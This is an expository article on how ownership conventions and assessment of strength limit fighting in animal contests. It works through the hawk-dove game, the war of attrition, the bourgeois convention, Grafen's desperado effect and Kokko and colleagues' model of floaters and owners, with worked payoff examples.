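# How ownership conventions and assessment of strength limit fighting in contests

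## Contests over a resource and why fighting wastes it

Animals of the same species often compete for a territory, mate or item of food that only one of them can have. Evolutionary game theory, which treats inherited behaviours as strategies in a game and measures their success by number of offspring, has been used to study these contests since the early 1970s. The two sides can together lose as much in a fight as the resource is worth, yet animals with dangerous weapons often settle contests with little or no fighting. Two kinds of rule could limit fighting in this way. One gives the resource to the animal in a particular role, such as the first to arrive. The other lets the contestants find out which of them is stronger, so that the weaker can leave early.

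Red deer stags on the Isle of Rhum in Scotland fight each autumn over access to females. Two stags lock antlers and push, each trying to twist the other into a bad position and get an antler point past his guard. Clutton-Brock (1982) reports in *The Functions of Antlers* that as many as 6% of rutting stags are permanently injured each year, and that some 25% show some damage after each rut, including broken antlers. He also cites a Polish moose population in which fights killed 4% of the bulls a year, a rate that would kill about a third of them over ten ruts. Red deer stags have reason to take the risk. In *The logical stag*, Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979) found that success in fighting and success in breeding were closely related, both within and across age groups.

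A contest is an encounter in which two individuals want the same indivisible resource. The stakes are V, the value of winning the resource, and C, the cost of losing a fight. Biologists measure both in expected offspring.

V is the difference in value between winning and losing, which can be much less than the full value of the resource. Suppose that a territory supports six offspring and the poorer ground nearby supports two. Then V is 4, because the loser can still raise two offspring on the poorer ground. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, uses the same comparison to explain why contestants do not simply share. If half the territory would support only one offspring, a contestant would do better to leave for the poorer ground.

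C consists mostly of injury, along with lost energy and time, and is hard to measure. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* that male fruit flies that fight more often die sooner, but that for most species nobody knows how much harm losing a contest does over a lifetime.

### The hawk-dove game

To predict how animals will behave, theorists look for a strategy that natural selection would leave in place. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, named it an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone plays it. Write E(J, I) for the average payoff to an individual that plays J against an opponent that plays I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

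- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost every opponent plays I, so the first condition is enough to keep J out. The second condition applies when J does equally well against I. J can then spread by chance until J players start to meet each other, and I must then do better against J than J does against itself.

The simplest model of a contest is the hawk-dove game. A hawk escalates, fighting in a way that risks injury until it is hurt or its opponent retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource, worth V, or being injured and losing C. When two doves meet, they settle the contest without injury, and each has an even chance of winning V. The table gives the payoff to the row player, first in terms of V and C and then for V = 4 and C = 10.

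| | Opponent escalates | Opponent displays |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate (hawk) | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Display (dove) | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

With these numbers, neither pure strategy is stable. A lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2 each, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks lose 3 each. Whichever type is rare does better, so the population settles at a mixture in which both do equally well. If opponents escalate with probability P, a hawk earns P(V − C)/2 + (1 − P)V and a dove earns (1 − P)V/2. The two payoffs are equal when P = V/C.

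That shows only that the mixture is in balance. To be stable, it must also meet the second condition, because every alternative does equally well against it. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) shows that, against an alternative that escalates with some other probability P′, the mixture does better than the alternative does against itself by (C/2)(P − P′)², which is always positive. In such a mixture, either every individual escalates at random in a fraction V/C of its contests, or a fraction V/C of individuals are lifelong hawks.

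For V = 4 and C = 10, contestants escalate 40% of the time, so both escalate and fight in 16% of contests. The average payoff is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2. If contestants settled every contest without fighting, each would win half the time and average 2. Fighting therefore reduces the average payoff by 40%.

Deadlier weapons reduce the waste from fighting because contestants escalate less often. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) point out that the probability of escalating multiplied by the cost of losing, C, always equals the value of the resource, V. If V is 4 and C doubles from 10 to 20, contestants escalate only 20% of the time, fights fall to 4% of contests, and the average payoff rises to 1.6.

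When V exceeds C, the only ESS is to escalate every time. This happens in nature when a loser would have little chance of reproducing later. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony. Leimar and McNamara (2023) give this example in *Game theory in biology* and conclude that prospects after the contest largely determine how dangerous fighting becomes.

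The exact fraction V/C is less reliable than the reasoning behind it, because the model assumes that hawks and doves differ only in how they fare in contests. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) show in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* that the predicted mixture can shift or vanish if one type also grows or breeds faster for other reasons.

### Waiting instead of fighting

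The hawk-dove game assumes that two doves can settle a contest without spending any time or energy. But if neither will fight or leave, something has to end the display. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, modelled this as a war of attrition. Each side has a limit, x, on the time and energy it will spend. The contest ends when the less persistent side reaches its limit. Both sides have then spent that lower amount, and the more persistent side takes the resource, worth V.

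No fixed limit is stable. If V = 4 again and everyone stays until the cost reaches 1, each contestant wins half the time and nets 2 − 1 = 1 on average. A mutant that stays until 1.01 wins every time and nets 3. The limit rises in this way until it passes 2, where contestants lose on average. A mutant that leaves at once then does better, with a payoff of zero.

The ESS is to draw the limit at random from the distribution

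p(x) = (1/V) exp(−x/V).

Under this distribution, the opponent's chance of quitting in the next moment is the same however long the contest has lasted. While the cost rises by a small amount d, the opponent quits with probability d/V. The expected gain from staying that much longer is V × d/V = d, which equals the added cost, so no limit does better than any other.

One of those equally good limits is zero. An animal that leaves at once spends nothing and wins nothing, so every other limit must also give an average net gain of zero. Adding up what both sides spend gives the same result. Each side's limit averages V, and the contest ends at the lower of the two limits, which averages V/2. Both sides spend that amount, so together they spend V on average, exactly what the winner gains. In about 14% of contests, even the winner spends more than V.

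Animals can use up the whole of V in a contest without using up the resource itself because, as Maynard Smith explains, V measures only the advantage of winning over losing. Two birds that contest an item of food use up, between them, the energy the loser will need to find another item, not all the energy in the food. On average, neither does better than a bird that gave way immediately.

Real contests fit the model only partly. Maynard Smith cites work from 1968 on Siamese fighting fish, whose contests varied greatly in length. Eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end, as expected if neither side reveals when it will quit. Damselflies fit less well. *Calopteryx* males settle territories by aerial contests that can be long, but *Wing Shape and Its Influence on the Outcome of Territorial Contests* cites evidence that winners end up with more fat than losers, so the outcome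 seems to depend on stamina rather than a random draw.

Animals need not randomise. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) describe models in which contestants differ in ways their rivals cannot observe, such as hunger, and each follows a fixed rule under which hungrier animals stay longer. The resource then goes to the contestant that values it more, but the contest can still waste more than this gains. In *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) shows that the contestants' combined losses equal, on average, what bidders would pay in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If private values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's value averages 2/3 and the two sides together lose 1/3, which leaves 1/3. Tossing a coin would leave an average of 1/2 because neither side would lose anything by contesting the resource, even though it would often go to the one that values it less.

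### Why selection leaves the waste in place

Before the 1970s, the usual explanation for restraint in animal fights was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that selection between whole groups is effective only in rather special circumstances, so restraint has to benefit the individual that shows it. The same reasoning explains why wasteful fighting persists. Everyone in the hawk-dove example would be better off in a population of doves, where the average payoff is 2 instead of 1.2, but the first hawk to appear there gets 4 and leaves more offspring than its neighbours. Selection acts on that difference, not on the population's average payoff. Likewise, in the war of attrition, the group does best when contests are very short and random in length, but any animal that stays slightly longer than the rest can exploit this.

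Maynard Smith and Price found a partial remedy in a computer simulation of five strategies. They reported it in their 1973 paper, which later writers often wrongly credit with the hawk-dove game. Winning earned 60 points and serious injury lost 100. Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other and −18.1 against "retaliators", which fight dangerously only if the opponent does so first. Retaliators averaged 29 against each other. So restraint can benefit an individual, provided that it fights back when attacked.

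However, retaliator is not strictly an ESS by the two-part definition above. In the same table of results, a "mouse", which never fights dangerously and flees if attacked, scores 29 against retaliators, the same as retaliators score against each other. Retaliators also score no better against mice than mice do against each other. Mice can therefore become more common by drift, and once they are common enough, strategies that test opponents with an occasional attack can profit from them. Retaliation also does not reduce what contestants lose by waiting. Two retaliators that never provoke each other must still settle which one leaves, and if they do so by trying to outlast each other, they are in a war of attrition.

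Maynard Smith remarked that rational players would agree to toss a coin and have the loser retreat at once. Animals cannot toss a coin or make such an agreement, but they do differ in ways that both contestants can see.

### Three ways for contestants to differ

Everything so far has assumed identical contestants, which real ones seldom are. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish three kinds of asymmetry.

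Winning can be worth more to one contestant than to the other. An owner that has explored its territory, settled its boundaries with the neighbours and built a nest there loses more by leaving than an intruder gains by moving in.

Contestants can also differ in strength, or more exactly in resource-holding potential (RHP), an individual's ability to win an escalated fight. The biologist Geoffrey Parker introduced the idea in 1974. Allen and Krofel (2017) write in *Resource Holding Potential* that body size, weapons, stamina and experience of earlier contests all contribute to RHP. They add that the contestant with the higher RHP does not always win, because an opponent that wants the resource more may fight harder.

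The third kind, an uncorrelated asymmetry, is a difference that both contestants can see but that affects neither the value of winning nor the chance of winning. An example would be which of two equal animals found the resource first, if finding it brought no other advantage. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference is completely neutral, but they used the pure case for the sake of argument. If even an irrelevant difference can settle a contest, then small differences in value or strength need not be large enough to explain the outcome by themselves.

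Differences in value and strength indicate which contestant has more to gain or would win a fight, so a weaker animal that can read them has a reason of its own to leave. An uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference unrelated to value or strength, gives no such information, but it can break the tie. Levin notes that a war of attrition also has equilibria in which one side quits immediately and the other never does, and these waste nothing. Identical contestants cannot tell which of them should quit, but an owner and an intruder can settle this with a rule such as the one Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, called "Bourgeois": escalate when owner, retreat when intruder.

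## How an arbitrary cue can settle a contest

Suppose every contest is between an owner and an intruder, each individual is the owner in half of its contests, and both sides know their roles. Ownership changes neither V nor the chance of winning a fight. A strategy now consists of an action for each role. Hawks escalate in both roles and doves display in both. Anti-bourgeois players reverse the bourgeois rule by retreating as owner and escalating as intruder. Maynard Smith and Parker also assume that the genes for a strategy do not affect how often an animal is the owner, so no strategy succeeds merely by being in the better role more often.

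In a bourgeois population, a rare newcomer's opponent displays when the newcomer is the owner and escalates when the newcomer is the intruder. The table gives the newcomer's payoffs for V = 4 and C = 10.

| Newcomer's strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average | Average in terms of V and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 | V/2 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 | V/4 |
| Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 | (3V − C)/4 |
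| Anti-bourgeois | 2 | −3 | −0.5 | (2V − C)/4 |

In a bourgeois population, bourgeois does best, so it is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). A dove loses half of what it could have kept as owner. A hawk gains nothing extra as owner, and as intruder it loses an average of 3 in fights. Nobody in the bourgeois population fights, and the average payoff of 2 is the most that contestants could share, so the convention recovers everything the mixed hawk-dove population lost by fighting.

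Bourgeois can also invade that mixed population, in which everyone escalates 40% of the time whatever their role. The mixture is stable only when players cannot base their choice on roles. Any strategy averages 1.2 against such opponents, so a lone bourgeois player has no advantage. But bourgeois players average 2 against each other, while the rest average only 0.8 against them. If bourgeois players make up a tenth of the population, they average 1.28 and the others 1.16.

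These figures assume that two doves lose nothing by displaying. A teaching example from the College of the Holy Cross drops that assumption and makes the resource worth 50. Two doves then average 15 each instead of 25, because displaying lowers both their payoffs. Bourgeois players still average 25 against each other, since the intruder gives way without a lengthy display. Against Bourgeois players, a hawk averages 12.5 and a dove 7.5.

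### The mirror image and the limits of the rule

This argument does not depend on what the roles are called. If everyone plays anti-bourgeois, owners give way to intruders, nobody fights, and everyone again averages 2. A bourgeois player in that population averages −0.5. When a population contains both conventions, the more common one does better, so whichever one more than half the population follows will tend to take over.

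In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated how learners settle on an ownership convention. In each round, every agent visited another and played a hawk-dove game. Agents repeated whatever had worked well, and learned separately how to behave as host and as visitor. When agents chose whom to visit at random and the payoffs were the same in both roles, the simulations split evenly between the convention that favours the host and the one that favours the visitor. The model explains why contestants might have an ownership rule, but not why the rule usually favours the owner in nature.

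Both conventions fail once V exceeds C. An intruder facing an owner that is sure to escalate gets 0 by retreating and an average of (V − C)/2 by fighting. If V rises to 12 while C stays at 10, fighting yields 1 on average, and a hawk in a bourgeois population averages 6.5 while bourgeois players average 6.

The cue must also be clear, because if two animals both take themselves to be the owner, both will escalate. It need not predict who would win a fight. In Maynard Smith and Parker's example, a difference in horn size can settle a contest even if it is a poor guide to the winner, provided the contestants can judge accurately whose horns are larger. Otherwise, fights are likely.

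### Conventions in waiting contests

Roles reduce losses even more in the war of attrition, where contestants without roles together lose an amount equal to V. Suppose owners are ready to persist until their losses reach some amount M, greater than V, and intruders leave at once. With V = 4 and M = 5, an intruder that outlasts the owner loses 5 to win 4. If owners would persist only until they had lost 3, the same intruder would make a net gain of 1 and the convention would break down.

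Owners never reach their limit of 5, because intruders leave first. Each animal wins half of its contests without a fight and averages 2, compared with zero for animals that pick their limits at random. Maynard Smith and Parker note that the reverse rule, in which the intruder persists and the owner leaves at once, is also stable here. They conclude that a contest with an uncorrelated asymmetry typically has two alternative ESSs.

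### Coin tosses and traffic lights

The ownership rule settles a contest in the same way as a coin toss. Suppose two players watch a coin. On heads, player one escalates and player two displays, and on tails they swap. With V = 4 and C = 10, the player whose turn it is to escalate gets 4 by escalating and 2 by displaying. The other player gets 0 by displaying and −3 by escalating. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, as long as the opponent follows it.

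Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a stable pattern in which players base their actions on a shared signal and no player gains by ignoring it. At a traffic light, for example, a driver with a green light goes because the cross traffic has a red one, and a driver with a red light stops because the cross traffic has a green one. Foley and colleagues treat bourgeois and anti-bourgeois as the two correlated equilibria that use ownership as the signal.

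In *Social norms as choreography*, the economist Herbert Gintis argues that social norms in general are better understood in this way than as Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' without any shared signal. He argues that Nash equilibria require players to know an implausible amount about each other. With a reliable signal, people need only share prior expectations, which he attributes to their culture, and obey the norm when doing so leaves them no worse off.

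But a shared signal can settle a contest only if the two sides respond to it differently. If two cyclists approaching a crossing both see a black cat and both take it to mean "stop", they avoid a crash but don't settle who goes first. Ownership has the advantage that normally exactly one of the two contestants is the owner.

### How a norm can arise without a designer

The biologist Erol Akçay uses the example of the black cat in *How superstitions spread* (2019), a University of Pennsylvania article about his work with Bryce Morsky. Somebody installed the traffic light and decided what its colours mean, but Akçay and Morsky wanted to know whether coordinated behaviour could arise when people had many possible signals and nobody to tell them which to follow.

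*Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (Morsky and Akçay, 2019) models a norm as a pair of beliefs, one that prescribes what to do on seeing a signal and one that describes what opponents will do. In the model, individuals follow a norm only if its prescription makes sense given its description, and they copy the norms of others who do well.

Some examples from the hawk-dove game show how this sorts the possible norms:

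- "Retreat as intruder, because owners always retreat" makes no sense even on its own terms. If owners always retreated, an intruder would do better to escalate, so nobody follows this norm.
- "Always escalate, because others always display" makes sense to someone who believes it. But when two believers meet, both escalate, and the description turns out to be false.
- "Escalate as owner and retreat as intruder, because others do the same" is a best reply to the behaviour it describes, and that behaviour is what its followers produce. The mirror-image norm passes the same test.

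Morsky and Akçay call norms of this last kind consistent, and they prove that in their model only consistent norms can be evolutionarily stable. A superstition can therefore become sensible to follow once enough people share it, even though the signal is otherwise unrelated to the contest. In 2019 the researchers still hoped to test experimentally whether people come up with such beliefs on their own.

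In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) applies a simplified version of the theory to the game of chicken, in which two drivers reach a crossing and each must stop or go. In a common version of the game, both get 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. Drivers who ignore all signals end up stopping two-thirds of the time and average about 2.33 each.

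An ordinary traffic light that always sends exactly one driver through would do slightly worse than this, with an average payoff of (3.5 + 1)/2 = 2.25. The drivers' combined payoff is higher when both stop, so the best signals sometimes stop both. They can't do this too often, because a driver who gets a stop signal and is confident that the other driver got one too will be tempted to go. With these payoffs, the signals can stop both drivers in up to half of all encounters, and drivers who follow them at that limit average about 2.63.

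In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, two doves share a total of V, and a hawk facing a dove takes all of V, so contestants lose nothing in total if one side always gives way. How much they can gain from an ownership rule therefore depends on whether any available outcome is better for them than one taking everything.

Puelma Touzel also simulated how the norms spread when drivers copy whoever earns more. Changing the mix of strategies by about one part in a thousand was enough to dislodge a population that ignored the signals. When the signals told both drivers to stop in half of encounters, nearly every starting population ended up obeying them. When this happened in only a fifth of encounters, a sizeable share of starting populations ended up doing the opposite of what the signals said. Drivers who reverse the signals crash whenever both are told to stop, so the reversed norm can compete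 only when that is rare. If the two drivers' signals always differ, as the roles of owner and intruder do, the two norms are mirror images and earn the same.

### When few can be owners

The analysis so far has assumed that every individual is the owner in half of its contests, but territories are often too scarce for that. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) replaces the half with a variable, f, the average share of an individual's contests in which it is the owner, and renames the bourgeois strategy "possessor".

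Suppose that only one individual in ten has a plot, and that everyone tries once to take each plot it does not own. Owners defend in most of their contests, while the other 90% of individuals only intrude. If a fraction g of individuals own a plot, f is g/(1 + g), which here is 1/11, or about 9%.

With V = 4 and C = 10, possessors now average 0.36 against each other, while a dove among them averages 0.18 and a hawk −2.36. The possessor strategy is still stable, and Yee shows that it remains so for any f above zero, provided that V is less than C. Scarcity increases a mutant hawk's disadvantage from 1.5 to 2.7, because the hawk is nearly always the intruder and so nearly always meets an owner that fights back. It reduces a dove's disadvantage from 1 to 0.18, because a dove does worse than a possessor only when it owns something, which rarely happens.

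The payoffs need some caution because Yee's 9% is an average over individuals, which gives a landless individual's few contests the same weight as an owner's many. Counted by contest, owners fill half of all roles however scarce the plots are, since every contest has one owner and one intruder. The stability result still holds, because it applies to any share above zero. A more serious limitation is that Yee keeps V and C fixed while ownership becomes rarer. An intruder with little hope of finding a plot elsewhere has more to gain by winning, which is the starting point of the biologist Alan Grafen's objection to the whole model.

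### Hume on stable possession

David Hume described possession as a convention long before biologists did, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). External goods are scarce, and others can take them without damaging them. Hume's remedy is a convention that leaves everyone in peaceful enjoyment of what they have. It rests on a "general sense of common interest", in which each person leaves others in possession of their goods because doing so is in his own interest, provided that they do the same for him. Hume compares this to two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. The rule arises gradually, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that breaking it causes.

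That explains why people would want some rule of possession, but not which one. Hume treats the choice of rule as a separate problem in *Of the rules, which determine property*. He grants that it would be better if everyone had whatever suited them best, but people would quarrel endlessly over who was best suited to what, and the rule is meant to end quarrels. So when a society first forms, its members let everyone keep what they already hold. Hume suspects that the imagination does more than public interest to determine such rules, because the mind already links a person with the thing in their hands and easily adds the link of property.

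Hume saw that an arbitrary cue can fail to settle a contest. In a story he retells, two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner threw his spear into the gates before his rival arrived, and the colonies then disputed which of them had taken possession. He thought the question was impossible to decide.

The hawk-dove model adds to Hume's account the condition that a rule of possession sustains itself only while V is less than C. The model also does not require foresight or a sense of common interest, since selection or the copying of successful neighbours is enough. The mirror-image rule is equally stable in the model, so Hume was right to treat the choice of rule as a separate problem. Neither Hume's rule nor the model's takes account of who would make the best use of the resource. Yee's second model suggests that trade could partly remedy this among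 people, because once possession is secure, individuals who trade do better than possessors who never do.

The comparison with rowing fits the model less well. The course notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) present the rowers and people without property rights as being in structurally similar situations, with the same incentives sustaining both arrangements. But each rower wants to row if the other does, while each side in a contest wants to escalate if the other will give way and to give way if the other will escalate. Hume's possessors also hold back because they expect others to do the same. A bourgeois intruder doesn't need that expectation, because it retreats from an owner that will fight, and when V is below C it would retreat even if it were never going to own anything.

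## When intruders have too little to lose to respect owners

The ownership rule is stable only while V is less than C, and Maynard Smith and Parker treated both as fixed. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) objected that V and C both depend on how the rest of the population behaves. If everyone respects owners, V can rise above C, and an intruder does better by fighting.

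### How respect for owners can undermine itself

V is the gain in expected offspring from owning a territory instead of retreating from it. V is high when everyone respects owners, because whoever wins a territory will probably keep it for a long time. It is lower when territories change hands often, because the winner will probably lose the territory soon.

C is the difference in payoff between retreating and losing a fight. In a population that respects owners, an intruder that retreats will breed only if it finds a vacant territory. If vacancies are rare, the intruder has little to lose by fighting, even if defeat means certain death. Where animals fight over territories, one without a territory has a reasonable chance of winning one later, so it has more to lose from death or injury.

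Respect for owners raises V, the value of winning, and lowers C, the loss from injury, and both changes make the rule less stable. According to Grafen, the rule fails when territories last for some time, animals need one to breed, and vacancies are rare. Small departures from these conditions make little difference.

Suppose that an owner can expect 4 offspring, an intruder that retreats can expect 0.2, and the loser of a fight dies. V is 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, and C is 0.2. An intruder that fights has an even chance of 4 offspring or none, so it averages 2, ten times what it would get by retreating. Now suppose that vacancies are common enough for a retreating intruder to expect 3. V falls to 1 and C rises to 3. Fighting still averages 2, so the intruder should retreat. When losers die and opponents are equally strong, retreating is better than fighting if an intruder's prospects are more than half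 as good as an owner's.

Intruders with little to lose may fight owners rather than retreat, which Grafen calls the "desperado effect". This can happen even when owners are much stronger. If retreating is worth 0.2 offspring and winning is worth 4, an intruder gains by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 5%. Owners can't keep such an intruder away just by displaying their strength, and have to fight.

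Owners face the same choice if an intruder is sure to attack. An owner that could expect only 0.2 offspring after being displaced should fight, but one that could expect 3 should leave and look for a vacancy. Desperation therefore makes both sides more willing to fight and does not by itself favour either.

The rule can survive where less is at stake. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, which may disappear within two hours while new ones form elsewhere. Males can probably also mate away from these patches, so all three of Grafen's conditions fail. An ownership rule could therefore be stable in these butterflies, but Leimar and McNamara note that later fieldwork did not confirm an early experiment that seemed to demonstrate one. Grafen also discusses male lions, which Maynard Smith thought settled disputes over females by ownership. Access to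 females matters greatly to a male lion over its life, but each dispute concerns only one female.

### Divisive asymmetries

The same problem affects other cues. Grafen calls an asymmetry divisive if respecting it creates a class of individuals that, from some point in their lives, will always be on the losing side. These individuals have no reason to respect the cue if they can breed only by winning contests.

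Adult size is divisive if it stays fixed, because the smallest adult would lose every contest for the rest of its life if smaller animals always gave way. If only winners breed, that animal loses nothing by fighting, however poor its chances.

Age is different because a young animal that gives way to older ones will eventually be old itself, and younger animals will then give way to it. If it fights now and dies, it loses the offspring it could have had later. A rule that favours the older contestant can therefore be stable, but one that favours the younger cannot, because an animal that has grown old would have to give way for the rest of its life.

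Unequal holdings may also undermine respect for ownership. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) models contestants of equal strength that hold different amounts of a resource. In this model, a strategy of leaving others' possessions alone but retaliating against theft is stable when holdings are fairly equal but fails when they are very unequal.

### Why owners might only seem to be respected

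Owners usually win, which is puzzling if intruders have so much to gain by fighting. Grafen suggests that many of these apparent victories are not contests over ownership. An animal looking for a vacancy has to approach territories to find out whether they are occupied, and it leaves when an owner appears. It may also test several owners before it fights the weakest. An observer would record many easy wins for owners and few serious fights, even though those few fights decided who owned the territories.

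On this account, the better fighters get the territories, and the total losses from fighting are roughly proportional to the number of animals without a territory. The ownership rule would explain why animals avoid each other from day to day, but not which animals hold territories or why territories change owners.

According to *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006), Eshel and Sansone argued in 1995 that fights make owners and intruders swap places, which keeps the two roles arbitrary. The paradoxical convention, in which owners give way to intruders, could therefore persist.

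Kokko and colleagues reply that this symmetry disappears once a model accounts for how fighting changes the population. The standard owner-intruder game cannot do this because, as *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) points out, it ignores how many individuals are in each role and how they move between roles.

### How fighting changes the number of rivals

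In the model of Kokko and colleagues, every territory has an owner, and the remaining animals are floaters, which search for a vacant territory or one they can win. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and every offspring starts as a floater. Apart from deaths in fights, owners die at a rate μT and floaters at a rate μF. When an owner dies from a cause other than fighting, the nearest floater takes its place.

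Each floater also visits ν occupied territories per unit of time and plays a hawk-dove game with each owner. The owner escalates with probability x and the floater with probability y, and the loser of a fight dies with probability δ.

The number of floaters settles where births equal deaths. For each territory there is one birth per unit of time. Deaths from other causes number μT among owners and μF × n among floaters, where n is the number of floaters per territory. Fights add another νδxyn deaths. Setting births equal to deaths gives

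n = (1 − μT)/(μF + νδxy).

More fighting therefore means fewer floaters, and those that survive find vacancies sooner because each floater fills them at a rate of μT/n. Fatal fights don't add to these vacancies directly, because a floater that kills an owner takes over the territory.

A floater's best choice depends on how its prospects compare with an owner's. In a population of constant size, the average newborn leaves one offspring, so a floater can expect one. C, the expected loss from a defeat, is the chance of dying after it, δ, multiplied by that one offspring. V, the gain from becoming an owner, is the number of offspring an owner can expect beyond one. If owners always defend, a floater gains by challenging them when an owner can expect more than 1 + δ offspring.

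In one example from Kokko and colleagues, half of losers die (δ = 0.5), floaters visit ten territories per unit of time, and both background death rates are 0.5. The table gives the results of the model's equations when owners always defend.

| Encounters in which floaters challenge | Floaters per territory | Average wait for a vacancy | V | C | Better choice for a floater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
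| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Challenge |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| All | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.5 | Wait |

A floater does better by challenging an owner when no other floaters do, because the wait for a vacancy is long and an owner's position is secure. If every floater challenges, waiting is better, because so many die that survivors hardly have to wait for a vacancy, and frequent attacks on owners make a territory less valuable. The population settles where floaters challenge in 10% of encounters.

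This feedback works in the opposite direction for owners. The more owners fight back, the more floaters die and the fewer challengers remain. A territory then becomes safer and more valuable, which gives owners more reason to defend it. The model therefore has no stable state in which owners defend only some of the time.

### Four possible outcomes

The model has four kinds of stable outcome:

- **Universal fighting.** Owners always defend and floaters always challenge. This is stable when floaters die quickly, owners live long, floaters come across few territories and fights are seldom fatal. In the example above, reducing the risk of death after a defeat from 50% to 10% is enough to make it stable.
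- **Full respect.** Owners always defend and floaters never challenge. This requires μT > 1/(1 + δ). An unchallenged owner can expect 1/μT offspring, so the condition means that it must expect fewer than 1 + δ. Even if every defeat is fatal, that is fewer than two.
- **Partial respect.** Owners always defend and floaters challenge in some encounters, just often enough to make V equal C.
- **The paradoxical convention.** Owners give way and floaters take over without a fight. This is stable when owners die quickly, floaters live long and come across many territories, and fights are dangerous. An owner then loses little by leaving, because it will soon find another territory.

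As in the basic hawk-dove game, a population in which nobody escalates is never stable.

Under partial respect, the fraction of encounters in which floaters challenge is

y* = μF[1 − (1 + δ)μT]/(δ²νμT),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. Floaters challenge less often when fights are more dangerous, when they come across more territories, or when owners die sooner from other causes. Partial respect resembles the mixed strategy in the hawk-dove game, except that only floaters vary their behaviour. It also avoids a difficulty that Grafen raised about full respect, which is why an intruder would ever confront an owner if it was always going to retreat.

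Grafen was therefore right that respect for owners can make fighting worthwhile. In the model, however, fighting can also make it worthwhile to respect owners, so the rule need not collapse completely when some intruders have reason to break it.

### Which outcome evolves

In the model, the paradoxical convention is stable whenever full or partial respect is, and sometimes when neither is. The outcome can therefore depend on where evolution starts. Kokko and colleagues took universal fighting as the most plausible starting point because it represents a population that has not yet evolved an ownership rule.

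They then drew 1,000 random sets of values. The two death rates and the risk of dying after a defeat ranged from 0 to 1, and the number of territories visited per unit of time ranged from 0 to 10. From universal fighting, the populations evolved as follows:

| Outcome | Number of draws |
|---|---|
| Universal fighting persisted | 398 |
| Full or partial respect for owners | 592 |
| Paradoxical convention | 10 |

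In the ten paradoxical cases, owners' background death rate averaged 44 times that of floaters, a ratio that is unlikely in nature. The model therefore explains why the paradoxical convention should be rare without assuming that owners are stronger or value the territory more.

Real species are not spread evenly over these ranges, so the counts do not estimate how common each outcome is in nature. The condition for full respect holds in about 31% of such draws, so roughly half of the 592 cases probably involve full respect. That share would be much smaller if most owners lived long enough to produce several offspring that survived to become floaters. The result also depends on starting from universal fighting, since a population that already followed the paradoxical convention could keep following it.

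### Adding differences in strength

Kokko and colleagues next modelled a population in which some individuals are strong and others weak from birth. Each animal knows only whether it is an owner or a floater, not which contestant is stronger. Strong animals tend to win territories and keep them, so ownership becomes a clue to strength.

In one example without strength differences, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters. When half of newborns were strong and the stronger contestant always won, challenges fell to about 23%. In the second case, 94% of owners were strong, but only 48% of floaters were. A randomly chosen floater would beat a randomly chosen owner only about 27% of the time, yet some challenges were still worthwhile.

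When floaters would otherwise have always challenged owners, differences in strength sometimes led them to respect owners in some encounters, but the change could be small. In one case, floaters still challenged in 78% of encounters. In this model, the changing number of floaters produces a tendency to respect owners, and differences in strength mostly reinforce it. Strength might have a larger effect if animals could judge an opponent's strength before fighting.

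### When thieves know which owners fight back

An intruder may only want to take some food and leave, rather than take over the whole territory. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, modelled this as a game in which the intruder first chooses whether to steal or look for food elsewhere. If it steals, the owner either lets it or attacks, and an attack harms both animals.

If thieves can't tell owners apart, an owner benefits from attacking only when the food it saves is worth more than what it loses by fighting. Suppose a thief takes 2 units of food whether or not the owner attacks, and each side loses 1 more unit if they fight. An owner that attacks loses 3 units instead of 2, so selection favours owners that never attack.

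This changes if thieves learn which owners are aggressive. If they steal from a peaceful owner in 80% of encounters but from an aggressive one in only 20%, the peaceful owner loses an average of 1.6 units per encounter and the aggressive one loses 0.6. Attacking is then the better strategy, even though it never saves any food from a thief that has already decided to steal.

Thieves also benefit from telling owners apart. A thief that can find 1.5 units elsewhere gains by stealing 2 from a peaceful owner but loses by stealing from an aggressive one, because the fight leaves it with only 1. Selection therefore favours cautious thieves when there is any variation among owners, and the presence of cautious thieves leads it to favour more aggressive owners.

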